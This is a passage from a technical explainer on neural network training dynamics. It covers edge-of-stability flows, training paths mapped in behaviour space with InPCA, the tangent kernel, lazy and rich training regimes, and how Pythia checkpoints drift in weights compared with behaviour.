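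The comparison covered three small networks, from 500 or 1,000 steps before the onset to as many as 3,000 steps after it. The repaired Rod Flow, the central flow and Edge Flow all stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the real oscillation than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was the most accurate on two of the networks, by a factor of three to four, and the central flow was slightly ahead on the third. In a longer run, the tracking error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit, then doubled when a third did.

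The oscillation flips sign at every step, its amplitude rises and falls over many steps, and the centre drifts more slowly still. Rod Flow averages out only the flips, while the central flow also averages out the rise and fall. With one direction at the limit, the amplitude and the excess sharpness follow equations like those for predators and prey, in which high sharpness makes the amplitude grow and a large amplitude lowers the sharpness. Averaged over a cycle, the squared amplitude is exactly the σ² of the central flow. With two directions at the limit, the rod swings between them, and its average over 250 steps nearly reproduced Σ.

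Regis and Chewi also derive both flows for optimisers with momentum, including Adam. Adam's limit applies to a sharpness rescaled to account for its separate step size for each weight, and this limit is 38/η at the common momentum setting of 0.9. The flows are still more accurate there than the simple continuous approximation, by a factor of about six on one network and twenty to thirty on the other two. No one has yet proved that any of these flows must stay near the real path, and all of them assume that every step uses the full dataset.

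### Minibatch noise

With minibatches, the oscillation no longer waits for the sharpness to reach the limit. Suppose that each gradient in the one-dimensional bowl has an independent random error with variance v. For S below 2/η, x then never comes to rest but fluctuates with variance

ηv / (S(2 − ηS))

This is about five times as large at 95% of the limit as at half the limit, and it grows without bound as S approaches 2/η. In a network, such fluctuations along a sharp direction produce the same ½x²∇S push as before, so noise should start to lower the sharpness before the run reaches the edge. This agrees with earlier experiments cited by Cohen and colleagues, in which minibatch training kept the curvature lower than full-batch training did. The bowl is a crude model because in a real network the size of the noise varies from place to place and each minibatch has its own curvature.

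Theorists usually describe minibatch training with stochastic differential equations, which add a random term to gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues point out that this term disappears as the batch grows to the whole dataset, leaving only gradient flow, which is wrong at the edge of stability. These equations therefore can't be accurate for every batch size and learning rate. Extending the central flow to minibatches is an open problem, and there may be no single smooth path that a noisy run oscillates around. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs even if it can't predict the weights.

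### When small disturbances matter

A different seed can change which capabilities the final model has, and even rounding errors can affect the training path. Before the edge of stability, the oscillation along the top eigenvector should decay towards zero, but Regis and Chewi found that rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ in the stored weights stop it from getting there. The remaining oscillation grows once the sharpness crosses the limit, so rounding errors affect when the sharpness comes back down. Regis and Chewi had to add a minimum rod length to their equations to get this timing right.

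The two-weight model shows how a tiny difference can also decide where a run ends. Under gradient flow, a run that starts at (0.1, −0.1) moves straight toward the saddle at the origin. Adding 10⁻⁷ to either weight sends it to (1, 1), and subtracting 10⁻⁷ sends it to (−1, −1). With η = 0.1, gradient descent takes roughly 170 steps to amplify the difference to the size of the weights. The same change made at the end of the run, near (1, 1), has no noticeable effect.

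Both endpoints give the output 1, so they are the same point in behaviour space. In parameter space, however, the straight line between them passes through the origin, where the loss is ½. Researchers call this rise a loss barrier and define it as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its ends. The earlier runs from (1, 0) and (2, 0) ended on the same branch of the valley, and the loss halfway between their endpoints is only about 0.002. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

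Jonathan Frankle, Stanislav Fort and others tested when a run's outcome becomes fixed. They trained a network for a while, made two copies and continued training each with different random choices, such as the order of the minibatches. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final models. The loss rose to a barrier along this line if they had made the copies early, but not if they had made them later, even though the final weights could still be far apart. By that later point, the noise still affects where the weights end up but no longer moves them into separate valleys. A high barrier on the straight line doesn't rule out a curved path with low loss.

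Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used a much gentler disturbance. They trained two copies of a classifier (VGG-16 or ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10) with the same initial weights and minibatch noise, and at one step added a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ to the weights of one copy. An early perturbation led to a substantial loss barrier between the copies later in training, and they disagreed about many test images. A later perturbation had far less effect. For VGG-16, a significant barrier appeared only if the perturbation came by about step 2,500 and the copies were compared after that step.

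At about the same step, the path of the weights changed direction. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this point marks a transition from chaotic to non-chaotic training. They support this with the tangent kernel, the matrix that describes how a small training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel changed a great deal early in training and then became more stable. For ResNet-20, this shift and the turning point both came between steps 100 and 500.

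The experiments show sensitivity to early perturbations, but calling it "chaotic" is an interpretation. Strictly, chaos means that nearby paths keep separating exponentially fast, and a barrier measured later shows only that they have separated. A single saddle produces the same contrast between early and late nudges in the two-weight model. The experiments also cover only two image classifiers on one dataset.

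In the robot-control experiment that Zhang, Yao and colleagues published in January 2026, a brief rise in the learning rate ruined only the PPO run. Their title claims more broadly that training instability follows low-dimensional dynamical principles, an interpretation that one such collapse doesn't establish. The edge of stability may explain some collapses of this kind, because doubling the learning rate η halves the sharpness limit and can leave a stable run suddenly far above it. But PPO also learns from data that its own controller generates, so a bad update spoils the data for the next one, and none of the equations above include that loop.

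## Measuring the path through behaviour space

A ResNet-50 and a fully connected network have different numbers of weights, and their individual weights don't correspond, so we can't meaningfully compare their paths through parameter space. But both turn a photograph into a list of class probabilities, so we can compare them in the same behaviour space by using the same probe set. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* to plot thousands of training runs together.

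### A distance between two classifiers

Suppose the probe set has N images and C classes. A checkpoint with weights w gives image n a probability pₙ(c) for each class c. Mao and colleagues combine these into one joint distribution over all the ways of labelling the whole probe set:

P_w(y₁, …, y_N) = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_N(y_N)

The product assumes that, for fixed weights and images, the labels are independent of one another. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so specifying a checkpoint's position takes 450,000 independent numbers.

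Two points in this space serve as landmarks. "Ignorance" gives every class probability 1/C on every image, and "truth" gives the correct label probability 1. Networks with the usual initial weights start near ignorance, and successful training brings them close to truth on the training images.

To compare two checkpoints with probabilities p and q, Mao and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

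d(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

The inner sum is the overlap on one image. It is 1 if the two checkpoints give the same probabilities and 0 if they put all their probability on different classes. The distance from a checkpoint to truth is half its cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, the distance from ignorance to truth is therefore ½ log 10, or about 1.15.

The logarithm in the Bhattacharyya distance keeps it from saturating when there are many images. The Hellinger distance, a common alternative, is 2 × (1 − the product of all the overlaps). Two classifiers with an overlap of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images are nearly identical, yet the product of their overlaps is about 10⁻²¹⁸, so their Hellinger distance is practically 2, the maximum. It is also practically 2 for two classifiers with an overlap of 0.9 on each image. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.01 for the first pair and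 0.105 for the second, regardless of the number of images.

### Progress from ignorance to truth

Networks learn at different speeds, so comparing two runs step by step can be misleading. If one run follows the same path as another at twice the speed, the two are in different places at almost every step. Mao and colleagues therefore replace the step count with a measure of each checkpoint's progress.

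The square roots of an image's C class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares sum to one. The shortest path between two such points along the sphere is an arc of a great circle. The geodesic from ignorance to truth follows such an arc for every image, at the same rate. Halfway along it, with ten classes, every image has a probability of 66% on its correct class and 3.8% on each of the others. A checkpoint's progress is the position, from 0 to 1, of the closest point on this geodesic, measured by the angle on the sphere averaged over images.

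Progress can be high even when accuracy is low. A completely confident classifier could misclassify two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 images and still have a progress of 1, because its average angle to truth is smaller than its average angle to any other point on the geodesic. Such cases were rare on the training images, where progress and error were strongly correlated (R² = 0.95).

Mao and colleagues compare two runs by interpolating between saved checkpoints, so that each run has a point at every value of progress. They then average the Bhattacharyya distance between points at equal progress. Because speed doesn't affect this comparison, two optimisers can count as nearly identical even if one needs far more steps.

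### A map with negative axes

The distances between checkpoints still have to be turned into coordinates before anyone can draw them. *Visualizing probabilistic models* (2018) introduced a method for this, intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), and used it to map the predictions that a cosmological model makes for different possible universes. InPCA treats each distance as a squared length. It puts the distances between m checkpoints in an m × m matrix D and centres it:

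W = −½ LDL

Here L is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry. The eigenvectors of W give the axes, and a checkpoint's coordinate on axis k is its entry in the k-th eigenvector times √|λₖ|, where λₖ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. With squared Euclidean distances, this is PCA, and no eigenvalue is negative. Other distances can produce negative eigenvalues, as *Visualizing theory space* (2017) explains for an earlier version of the method.

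Even with three classifiers, one image and two classes, the distances between classifiers can fail to form a triangle when treated as squared lengths. Suppose the first classifier gives the classes 99% and 1%, the second gives 1% and 99%, and the third gives 50% each. The first two are 1.61 apart, and the third is 0.26 from each of them. Taking square roots gives sides of 1.27, 0.51 and 0.51, and the two short sides add up to less than the long one.

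InPCA avoids this problem by subtracting squared differences along some axes instead of adding them, as special relativity does when it combines space and time. It places the confident classifiers 0.635 on either side of the undecided one along an ordinary axis, and shifts the undecided one by 0.384 along a subtracted axis. The squared distance between the undecided classifier and either of the others is then 0.635² − 0.384² ≈ 0.26, as required.

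The map reproduces every distance exactly when all its axes are included. A drawing of it can still mislead, because squared differences along negative axes should be subtracted, but a viewer judging distance by eye adds them. In the CIFAR-10 map, the second-largest axis was negative, and some trained networks appeared more than 4 units from truth although their real distance was below 0.2.

### What thousands of runs have in common

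Mao and colleagues set up 3,120 training configurations on CIFAR-10 and kept 2,296 after excluding those in which training broke down numerically. The networks ranged from 0.3 million to 44 million weights and covered six architectures: a fully connected network, two convolutional designs (AllCNN and ConvMixer), a small and a large residual network, and a Vision Transformer. The runs also differed in optimiser, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and seed. About 70 checkpoints per run gave 151,407 points in total.

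Three dimensions of the InPCA map had an "explained stress" of 76%, and fifty had 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 checkpoints from three architectures, three dimensions gave 84%. The explained stress of the first d dimensions is

1 − √(Σ_{k>d} λₖ² / Σₖ λₖ²)

The square root makes the fit look worse than it is. A score of 76% means the root is 0.24, and 0.24² is about 0.06, so the three dimensions leave about 6% of the sum of squared entries of W unexplained. For ImageNet, the unexplained share is under 3%. These percentages are not comparable with the variance shares of ordinary PCA, which use the eigenvalues without squaring them.

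A single random walk would score about 92% on this measure with three dimensions, so a high score alone isn't evidence of structure. It is surprising, though, that thousands of runs share the same few dimensions. If 2,296 random walks were unrelated, each would move in its own directions, and three dimensions would capture almost nothing of them. Runs in parameter space do look unrelated in this sense. When Mao and colleagues applied PCA to the weights of one configuration trained from different initial weights, the share of variance explained by the top components fell in proportion to the number of initialisations.

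When Mao and colleagues grouped the paths by their distance at equal progress, the groups corresponded mainly to architecture, with the convolutional networks (including the residual ones) in one cluster and the fully connected networks and Vision Transformers elsewhere. The optimiser and batch size had the next largest effect, though it was small. Among convolutional networks, for example, runs trained with Adam were more like each other than like runs trained with plain gradient descent. Weight decay and augmentation made little difference on the training images. The large residual network followed nearly the same path as the small one but got further in the same number of steps.

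The seed also mattered little. The median distance between a checkpoint and the average of its configuration's runs at the same progress was about 0.05, compared with 1.15 between ignorance and truth. InPCA treats these distances as squared lengths, so the gap is smaller on the map, where 0.05 corresponds to about a fifth of the length from ignorance to truth.

### Other images and other distances

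The similarity is weaker on images the networks haven't trained on. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as the probe set, three dimensions gave 63%, which leaves about 14% of the squared entries unexplained. The similarity is weaker partly because the paths no longer end in the same place. The median error on test images was about 10% for the large residual network and 40% for the fully connected one. Networks with the same architecture still tended to make the same mistakes, but the fully connected networks and Vision Transformers each split into two branches, one with data augmentation and one without. Augmentation therefore affected behaviour on new images more than the training-set map suggests.

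The kind of probe images seems to matter more than the number. Mao and colleagues built the axes from only 50 of the 50,000 training images, and these axes still preserved the full set of distances fairly well, although small subsets of the test images gave blurrier maps. All of these subsets came from the same dataset, so we cannot tell from them whether the paths would also stay together on other kinds of images, such as damaged photographs or drawings.

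The choice of distance affects the shape of the map more than the number of dimensions, which is fairly robust. Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding*, developed a method related to InPCA that uses the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of probabilities. This divergence puts truth infinitely far away, which stretches out the end of training. In small experiments by Mao and colleagues, the method gave slightly higher explained stress in three dimensions than InPCA did. Ordinary PCA on the probabilities also found few dimensions, with 91% of the variance in the first three. But its map showed the architectures much further apart and the geodesic close to the training paths, although the geodesic is far from all of them in Bhattacharyya distance.

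### Why so few dimensions are enough

Some of the similarity follows from the set-up, because nearly all the runs start near ignorance and move towards truth, which gives them one direction in common. Mao and colleagues suggest that the other two directions describe how the paths bend at the start and at the end. To check this, they built a three-dimensional map from four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks early and late in training. After they removed checkpoints far from the main group, this map preserved the distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original map.

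The bend probably reflects the order in which networks learn the images. On the geodesic, predictions for every image improve at the same rate and the correct class is always the most probable, so the training error is zero from the first step. Real networks learn easy images first and confusing ones later. If mostly the same images are easy for different networks, their paths bend in the same way.

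Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical explanation based on linear regression. Let r be the list of a linear model's errors on its training examples. Gradient descent with step size α changes it by

r(t+1) = (I − αK) r(t)

where K is the matrix of inner products between pairs of inputs, divided by the number of examples. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ. In many real datasets the eigenvalues fall off roughly geometrically, a pattern that physicists call "sloppy".

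Suppose that each eigenvalue is 1/e times the one before, starting from 1, and α is 0.5. After 100 steps, the error along the first direction is gone, but 40% remains along the fifth and over 99% along the tenth. The error along the tenth direction is also small to begin with, typically about 1% of that along the first if the model starts with predictions near zero and the targets come from a random linear rule. Nearly all the visible movement therefore happens in a few directions, regardless of the number of examples.

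In the analysis, the dimension also depends on two factors besides the decay of the eigenvalues. The first is the size of the true weights relative to the initial ones. If the initial weights are small, all runs begin with almost the same predictions and their paths stay together. When the true weights were at least about nine times larger than the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions held 95% of the variance across a broad range of settings. The second factor is the number of training steps. Longer training generally raises the dimension, because errors along the fast directions soon vanish while differences between starting points persist along the slow ones.

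Mao and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that the low dimension comes from the task, not from a limit on what deep networks can represent. The same networks can fit random labels, which is convincing evidence against such a limit. The claim that the task is responsible needs qualifying, because two results from the 2023 paper show that neither learnable labels nor sloppy inputs are necessary for a low dimension.

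In one of these experiments, they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The paths were still low-dimensional, so the cause can't be a learnable relation between images and labels. They then retrained AllCNN networks from the ends of these paths on the correct labels. The new paths went back towards ignorance and joined the usual route, in most cases within about three passes through the data.

The other experiment used artificial inputs with 200 dimensions. The variance either fell off steeply from one dimension to the next (sloppy inputs) or was the same in all of them (even inputs). When the networks started near ignorance, ten dimensions gave an explained stress of 87% for both versions. Using ten widely separated starting points lowered this only to 85%, but the paths merged quickly with sloppy inputs and stayed more distinct with even inputs. The 2023 paper names two causes, the structure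 of the data and the common starting point. The linear analysis supports both, although its summary emphasises the task. *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers both papers, also presents the linear results as support for these experiments.

Linear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 pass through predictions similar to those of deep networks. Axes built only from the linear classifiers' checkpoints also represent the deep networks, though less accurately than axes built from the deep networks themselves. But the linear analysis uses squared error and keeps K fixed. In a deep network the tangent kernel takes the place of K, and Zhou and colleagues found that it changes a great deal early in training. The explanation is therefore most doubtful in that early period, when networks change fastest.

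The results are also limited to image classifiers. The 2025 paper finds steeply falling eigenvalues in text and birdsong too, which makes similar results plausible there, but those eigenvalues describe the inputs, not the training paths. The thesis reports a low dimension for other ways of training, such as transfer learning and self-supervised learning.

### Funnels and separate paths

*Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (Agudelo, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond images and neural networks. Its method records only the predicted label for each training example and measures the distance between two checkpoints as the fraction of examples on which they disagree. It then groups similar checkpoints so that no two in a group differ by more than a chosen threshold. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and an arrow joins two nodes whenever a run moves from one to the other. For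 regression, the method sorts the predicted numbers into ten bins and treats the bins as labels.

On four classification datasets, 30 runs of a fully connected network started at different nodes but soon merged into a common route and ended in the same region. Runs of XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, also merged, but they shared only the last few steps.

They then trained networks on shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all 20 runs. The networks fitted at least 99% of the shuffled labels in the classification tasks, but their paths stayed separate. Global efficiency, which measures how easily one can get from node to node, fell from 0.31 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. When Agudelo and colleagues randomised the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in steps of 20%, the funnel broke up gradually. They suggest that with real labels, learning some examples helps with others,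 so different runs pass through similar partial solutions.

This is compatible with the low-dimensional paths that Mao and colleagues found for random labels, because paths can lie in a few dimensions without passing through the same points. The two methods also use distances that give different results, most of all at the start of training. Two untrained networks can be almost identical by Bhattacharyya distance yet predict different labels from each other on every image, if each gives its top class only slightly over 10% probability. Together, the results suggest that a real relation between inputs and labels makes runs share intermediate predictions, but that paths can be low-dimensional without one.

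The graphs also depend on the grouping threshold, which Agudelo and colleagues chose by hand for readability when comparing the methods on classification. Two networks that each fit 99.4% of the same shuffled labels disagree on at most 1.2% of the examples, so the threshold can determine whether their endpoints share a node.

A comparison by Agudelo and colleagues on three regression tasks shows that the shape of the paths depends on the learning method as well as the task. One of their three methods, symbolic regression, evolves formulas through random changes and selection instead of following a gradient. Its runs scattered in many directions and ended far apart, while the other two methods produced funnels on the same data. Symbolic regression also fitted the data less well, with an average test R² of 0.91 on the energy-efficiency task against more than 0.99 for the others, so some of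 the scatter may come from runs that stopped short of a good solution.

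## Why movement in weights and movement in behaviour differ

A network's architecture defines a map from parameter space to behaviour space, because each list of weights produces one set of outputs on the probe set. The map doesn't preserve distances. A large change in the weights can leave the outputs almost unchanged, while a small change in another direction can alter them a great deal.

### Many weight settings, one function

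If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. The model is now at a different point in parameter space, but its outputs are the same. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these and other changes to the weights that do not change the function.

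Some of the changes are continuous. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. Any positive factor works, just as multiplying a and dividing b by the same number preserves ab in the two-weight model. Transformers have many more such symmetries. Their attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, use the product of two weight matrices, and in the standard design, multiplying the first by any invertible matrix can be undone in the second. For a head of size 64, that alone gives 4,096 directions in which the weights can move without changing the model's behaviour.

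Reordering neurons produces separate copies of a model, whereas rescaling connects equivalent models along a continuous path. Some networks have other redundancies too. For example, a ReLU neuron that never switches on contributes nothing, so its weights can change in ways that neither reordering nor rescaling would produce.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes under one of these transformations is a property of the chosen weights, not of the function. Sharpness is one such quantity, since the two runs from (1, 0) and (2, 0) ended with the same function but with sharpnesses of 2.2 and 4.5. Because many settings of the weights give the same function, image classifiers with unrelated weights can also pass through similar predictions.

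### The tangent kernel

Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, and ∇f(x) for the list of that output's derivatives with respect to the weights. When the weights move, the output changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. For a squared-error loss, L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², gradient flow moves the weights at

dθ/dt = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ)

Substituting the second expression into the first gives the motion in behaviour space:

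df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),  where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the tangent kernel. If the gradients for two inputs are at right angles, training on one input does not change the other's output. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the kernel depends on the current weights and the network's parameterisation, as well as on the inputs.

The kernel also determines how fast the weights and outputs move. Let r be the list of errors on the training set, and suppose it lies along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ. The weights then move at speed √λ‖r‖ and the outputs at speed λ‖r‖. The same speed in parameter space therefore produces faster movement in behaviour space when λ is larger.

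In the two-weight model, with its single training example, the kernel is a² + b². The points (0.707, 0.707) and (5, 0.1) both give the output 0.5, so they have the same error and the same position in behaviour space. The kernel is 1 at the first point and about 25 at the second. Under gradient flow, the weights move 5 times as fast at the second point as at the first, and the output changes 25 times as fast. One finite step with η = 0.1 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.55 at the first point and to 1.75 at the second, past the target of 1.

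Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine what a model will do next, even when the probe set is the entire training set. In this model one extra number is enough. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the output s obeys

ds/dt = (1 − s) √(c² + 4s²)

where c = a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a larger version exactly, with a whole list of weights in place of b. They too find that starts with the same output follow differently shaped paths according to the value of the conserved quantity. Large networks have no such shortcut, and predicting the outputs requires the kernel itself.

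### Lazy and rich training

When training starts from (5, 0.1), the kernel of the two-weight model rises only from 25.01 to 25.07. Treating it as constant predicts that the error shrinks as e^(−25t), which is an excellent approximation. From (0.707, 0.707), the kernel doubles. From (0.01, 0.01), it grows ten-thousandfold, and the output stays near zero for a long time before rising along an S-shaped curve.

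Training is called lazy when the kernel hardly changes and rich when it changes substantially. In the lazy case, the errors follow a linear equation, dr/dt = −Kr. This is the equation for linear regression from the previous section, with the tangent kernel in place of the inner products between inputs. The network can still be a complicated function of its inputs, because only its dependence on the weights has to be nearly linear.

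Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model can be made lazy by multiplying its output by a large constant, as long as the output starts near zero. The two-weight model shows why. Starting from (1, 0) with output ab, the kernel has to grow from 1 to 2.24 for the output to reach the target. If the output is 100ab instead, ab only has to reach 0.01 to produce the same change in output, so the weights barely move and the kernel changes by 0.02%.

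Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the difference in a nonlinear network. They trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Width has a similar effect. With the usual initial weights, a network becomes lazy as its layers grow infinitely wide, because tiny changes in many weights add up to a large change in the output. Shrinking the final layer in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width forces the weights to move more and makes training rich.

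Lazy theory can predict how fast each part of the error disappears and how well the final model does on new data. It also explains why networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is often close to the lazy regime. But the theory can't explain how a network forms new internal features, because in the infinitely wide lazy limit the hidden neurons' activity on a given input stays essentially the same. It also often overestimates how much data a network needs, and it doesn't capture the behaviour around saddles.

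Rich training includes those phenomena, but it has no general solution, so theorists solve special cases, such as linear networks or tasks with simple artificial data. The overall size of the initial weights doesn't determine which regime applies. Kunin and colleagues found that fast rich learning in linear networks requires layers of balanced size. In nonlinear networks, an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up rich learning.

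It also matters how one measures the change in the kernel. Kunin and colleagues use a distance that ignores overall scale:

S = 1 − ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖Kₜ‖)

The two-weight model is always lazy by this measure, because its kernel is a single number and can only change in scale. The measure detects changes in which inputs affect which others, and this is closer to what people mean by learning features.

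A single run can also pass from one regime to the other. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's kernel, measured on ten training examples over 800 passes through the data, changed sharply in the first 50 passes and looked almost constant after about 200. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other image classifiers. Late training may therefore be nearly lazy, but with a kernel learned during the rich period, so a calculation from the initial weights would still be wrong. With only ten examples measured, the kernel may also still be changing on others.

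The calculation is feasible for small language models. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) computes a version of the kernel for the hidden states of pretrained Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights.

### Language models on the move

Researchers can also measure how far a model moves in each space without using the kernel. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) did this for Pythia, using 10,000 texts from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was trained. A checkpoint's coordinates in behaviour space are the log-probabilities it assigns to these texts, which together form its log-likelihood vector. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa et al., 2025) introduced these coordinates to compare models with different architectures.

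Distances between the vectors can be used to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let d be the log-likelihood of a text under one model minus its log-likelihood under another. The KL divergence is the average of d over texts that the first model generates. Because the second model's probabilities sum to one, the average of e^(−d) over those texts is 1. If d follows a bell curve, its average must therefore equal half its variance. For this reason, Kishino and colleagues subtract each model's mean from its vector. The squared distance between two vectors, divided by the number of texts, is then the variance of d, which is about twice the KL divergence. The approximation assumes that the probe texts resemble what the models would generate.

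Divergence here is measured in bits per byte of text. The texts themselves carry about 0.71 bits per byte, judging by the best model's predictions. Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by a median of 0.067 in the first 50,000 steps and 0.011 in the last 50,000. Models with 410 million weights trained from different seeds ended about 0.12 apart. In a separate test on 50 popular models, rounding the weights to 8 bits produced a median divergence of 0.44, far more than 1,000 steps of late training did in Pythia. These were different models, but the result shows that small changes to weights can have large effects on behaviour.

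The late slowdown could simply reflect smaller training steps, so the growth of distance over time is more informative. Kishino and colleagues fitted the squared distance from a starting checkpoint to a power of the number of steps since then:

squared distance ∝ (elapsed steps)^c

A random walk has c = 1, steady motion in a straight line has c = 2, and a point that jitters around a fixed position has c near 0. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponent was around 1 for the weights and around 0.2 for behaviour. Over ten times as many steps, the squared distance therefore grows about 10 times in parameter space and only 1.6 times in behaviour space. The exponents for each model size, with the tenfold growth they imply, are:

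| Weights in model | Exponent, weights | Exponent, behaviour | Growth, weights | Growth, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6× | 1.4× |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8× | 1.6× |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1× | 1.6× |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9× | 1.8× |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3× | 2.1× |

The difference is much smaller early in training, when the exponents are about 1.2 and 0.8. The behaviour exponent rises with model size, so 0.2 may be too low for larger models. Each fit uses only about ten distances because the saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

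Kishino and colleagues suggest that the map from weights to behaviour folds the training path, so that distant points in parameter space can land close together in behaviour space. They think this happens because many weight settings give the same function, particularly settings that differ only in the order of hidden neurons. They measure the folding by the ratio of the two exponents, which is between 0.14 and 0.36. They stress that this ratio describes the map only along the training path, and they call their account of the causes preliminary.

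Reordering seems unlikely to explain much of the effect. The reordered copies of a model are separate points, and a run would have to travel from one to another for the redundancy to matter. Continuous rescaling doesn't obviously explain it either. Moving along a rescaling direction changes no output, so every minibatch gradient is perpendicular to it, and only finite steps, weight decay or the optimiser's adjustments can move a model along it. Oyama and colleagues also blended the weights of three related Llama-2 models in 36 proportions and found that the resulting grid stayed recognisable in behaviour space. This is evidence against severe crumpling, though only in two directions and among closely related models.

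Kishino and colleagues also mention flat regions of the loss, which give a simpler explanation. The weights soon stop spreading in the steep directions but can keep drifting in the flat ones, as in the random walk in a bowl that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed. If the outputs depend mainly on the steep directions, behaviour stops spreading even while the weights keep drifting.

On this explanation, behaviour is stable because the loss constrains it, so it might drift more on texts unlike the training data. Kishino and colleagues haven't tested this. A second random sample of 10,000 texts gave almost the same distances (correlation 0.99), but that sample also came from the Pile.

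### The largest movements need not matter most

Honarvar's *Mode Dynamics* traces changes in a model's outputs to particular directions of movement in its weights. It uses 51 checkpoints of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, from the start of training to the end, and breaks down the 50 updates between them into movement along 50 perpendicular directions, called modes. For each mode, Honarvar multiplied the movement along it by the rate at which the outputs change in that direction, and added up the results along the path. The modes can then be ranked both by how far the weights moved along them and by how much that movement changed the outputs.

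The five modes with the largest effect on the outputs reproduced the total change in the model's token scores on new text with an R² of 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The five modes that moved the most had an R² of only 0.13. With the top 20 modes from each ranking, the values were 0.97 and 0.94, and the two rankings were strongly correlated overall (0.88). Large movements therefore usually do affect the outputs, but selecting only the few largest can miss the modes with the most effect.

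Honarvar also tested the lazy approximation by keeping all 50 modes but calculating their effects only at the initial weights. R² fell to −0.02 because the relation between weights and outputs had changed too much during training for those effects to have any predictive value.

These scores depend on what counts as a change in behaviour. R² gives equal weight to all 50,304 possible tokens, most of which are unlikely to come next. Even the reconstruction from 20 modes, with an R² of 0.97, never had the same top token as the trained model. The five modes with the most movement did better by KL divergence than the five with the largest output effect. The comparison covers one small model, and Honarvar ran it after seeing the main results.

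In a separate experiment, Honarvar tested whether the influential modes are needed for learning. Honarvar trained small transformers to find a repeated symbol and output the one that had followed it earlier, then restarted them from the same weights and blocked all movement along the most influential mode. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new examples averaged 30% with that mode blocked and 96% with unrestricted training. Accuracy averaged 89% when the blocked mode had a similar amount of movement but less effect on the outputs. Each average covers five seeds, and results varied widely between seeds. The runs stopped at 10,000 steps, so the blocked networks may have been slow to learn the task rather than unable to.

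## How new directions appear when training leaves a saddle

When the two-weight model starts from (0.01, 0.01), its output s = ab grows from the first step, and one equation governs the whole run. The output's S-shaped rise can still look as if something had switched on partway through, because the early growth is too small to see.

With target 1, the Hessian at the origin has zeros on its diagonal and −1 off it. Its eigenvalues are −1, along (1, 1), and +1, along (1, −1). Under gradient flow, a small displacement grows as e^t along (1, 1) and shrinks as e^(−t) along (1, −1), so (1, 1) is the escape direction. A run that starts at (0.02, 0) has a component (0.01, 0.01) along the first direction and (0.01, −0.01) along the second. By t = 3, the first component has grown about twentyfold and the second has shrunk about twentyfold, so the weights are near (0.2, 0.2). Runs that start close to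 the origin therefore tend to reach a ≈ b while the output is still small.

If a = b and the target is c, the output obeys

ds/dt = 2s(c − s)

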